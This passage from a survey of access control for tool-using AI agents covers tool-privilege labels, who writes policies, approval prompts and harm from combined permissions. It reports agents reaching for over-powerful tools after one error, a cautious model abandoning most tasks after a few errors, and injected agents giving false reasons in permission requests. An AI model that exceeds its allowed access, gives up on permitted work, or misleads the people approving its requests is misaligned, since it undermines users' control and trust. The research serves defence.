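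In a companion experiment, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose weaker tools when they can see how powerful each one is. They gave eight models 544 tasks. Each task came with three standard tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could complete it. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the personnel system or write directly to the company database. The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

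The table gives results for the five larger models. A model used a powerful tool "too early" if it did so before trying every standard tool.

| Model | Too early, no labels | Too early, with labels | Finished with standard tools only, no labels | The same, with labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
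| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Labels in the same format but with irrelevant information, such as a tool's response time, did not reduce the early use of powerful tools, so the models were responding to the content of the labels. But for most models, the relevant labels alone only delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, tried each standard tool once and then turned to a powerful one, although retrying a standard tool would have worked. Agents did better when they were also told to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error.

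Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cautious and rarely used a powerful tool, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the failure. The experiment did not include the newest models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Parkinson and colleagues used to draft the labels. Labels are easy to add, but models can ignore them, so the researchers recommend using them alongside enforcement.

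### Who writes the policy

An Android app's developer knows what the app is for and selects its permissions from a standard list. Other people can inspect the code to see whether the app needs those permissions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that no developer knows an agent's task in advance, and that there is no fixed program to inspect, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

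In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to comment, but its context may now contain text from strangers, which could influence any new policy. Clearing the context before writing the new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

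Several parties could write the policy, and each lacks something:

| Who writes it | Example | What they know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer or an IT department | MXC policies | The usual tools and the company's rules | The user's next request |
| A website's developers | ceLLMate's sitemaps and policies | What each request to the site does | Which actions the user wants today |
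| The service that receives the call | PAuth | The request and the service's own tools | Details the user left out |
| A language model | Progent's rules | The request and what the agent has found so far | A reliable way to ignore hostile text |
| The user | Approval prompts | What they want | Often, the knowledge to judge a technical step |

The policy is meant to limit the damage when a language model goes wrong, so having a language model write it seems circular. The problem is smaller if the model writes the policy from the request alone, before hostile text can reach the model, and if ordinary software then enforces it. Changing the policy later is riskier. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend writing policies in languages that support formal reasoning, so that people can determine how a change affects the agent's overall access. Progent's solver does this for changes to Progent's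 own rules.

Policies can still contain honest mistakes, and Goel warns that an error can create a vulnerability or break something that worked. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed policies written by hand soon become inadequate, because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts. But some prohibitions hold for every task, such as a company's ban on sending customer records outside the company. Progent applies these standing rules before the rules written for the task, which cannot override them. This suggests that people who know the systems should write the permanent prohibitions, a model should narrow access for each task, and the user should decide only when the agent needs more access.

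### Approval prompts

Vista's User Account Control also relied on the user's approval, asking whether a program could have administrator rights. A coding agent that asks before every command requests much narrower permission, but far more often, and the user may need to understand a line of code to answer. Developers could reduce Vista's prompts by rewriting programs to work without administrator rights. An agent's developer cannot remove prompts in the same way because the agent's commands differ from one request to the next.

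In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That rate is consistent with people clicking without reading, but careful users would also approve most prompts if few requests were harmful. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who refuses only those ten approves 99%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. To tell careful users from careless ones, a study would have to measure how many harmful requests people approve.

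There are still good reasons to ask users for permission less often. Zhang and colleagues note that people avoid or switch off security measures that are too much trouble, as users of Codex on Windows could do by choosing Full Access mode. Sharma and colleagues expect people to turn on automatic approval when they face a stream of technical questions. Of their 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Asking about each call would also have meant asking about intermediate results the user had never mentioned, such as a card balance.

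Task-specific policies can remove many of these questions. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the proposed rule changes would have needed approval, because the rest left the agent's access the same or reduced it. Elastic least privilege groups requests. In the simulated attack, the owner received one question about 22 private repositories during a job that was supposed to summarise issues. A single request like this is easier to recognise as suspicious than 22 separate questions.

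The wording of a permission prompt matters too, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may give a convincing but false reason for its request. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the system that issues permissions provide the explanation and list only facts, such as the task and the access requested.

Human review reduced successful attacks to zero in Progent's tests, but this was close to a best case because the reviewer's job was to find and remove inappropriate rules. Maria is halfway through her invoices and mainly wants the summary finished, so she may review the rules less carefully.

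### When permitted steps combine into harm

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents, because permissions that are each justified can cause harm in combination. In a worked example set in an imaginary company, one agent requests the release of some information and supplies evidence for the review, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides. Each has only the access its job requires, so someone who reviewed the permissions one at a time would find nothing wrong, yet the first agent can influence the decision that gives it access to the information.

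Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence others, through shared files or direct messages, and searching the map for such paths. The company would also limit the range of actions any one agent can bring about, directly or through others. The method assumes the worst about every connection, so it would flag some arrangements that never cause harm. Parisel has not tested it on a real company.

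The objection applies to a single agent as well, since the fraudster's attack uses only the permissions that Maria's own task requires.

The best reply is that least privilege has never required people to judge permissions one by one. Saltzer and Schroeder's wording refers to a *set* of privileges, and a policy can forbid a combination of privileges while allowing each one on its own. The ban in elastic least privilege works this way. It also counts past access, so a session that has read private data is still treated as containing it after the permission to read has expired. Parisel's position is close to this, since the paper presents least autonomy as an addition to access control, not a replacement for it.

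But a ban on combinations can obstruct ordinary tasks. Maria's invoices are private, strangers wrote them, and her email goes to someone outside. Her errand combines all three elements, so the ban would either stop it or require an exception each time. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for a programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository.

CaMeL can allow Maria's errand because it checks how the ingredients connect. The email may go to the accountant's address because that address came from Maria's request, while an address from an invoice would fail the check. This answers Parisel better than a shorter list of permissions does, but it brings back CaMeL's difficulty with tasks that nobody can plan in advance.

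Neither approach deals fully with harm that spans several sessions or agents. One agent might save Maria's figures in a shared file on Monday, and another might read the file on Tuesday and email it to a stranger. The ban in elastic least privilege would miss this if the second agent belonged to someone else, because it cannot follow data passed to an unrelated party. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems.
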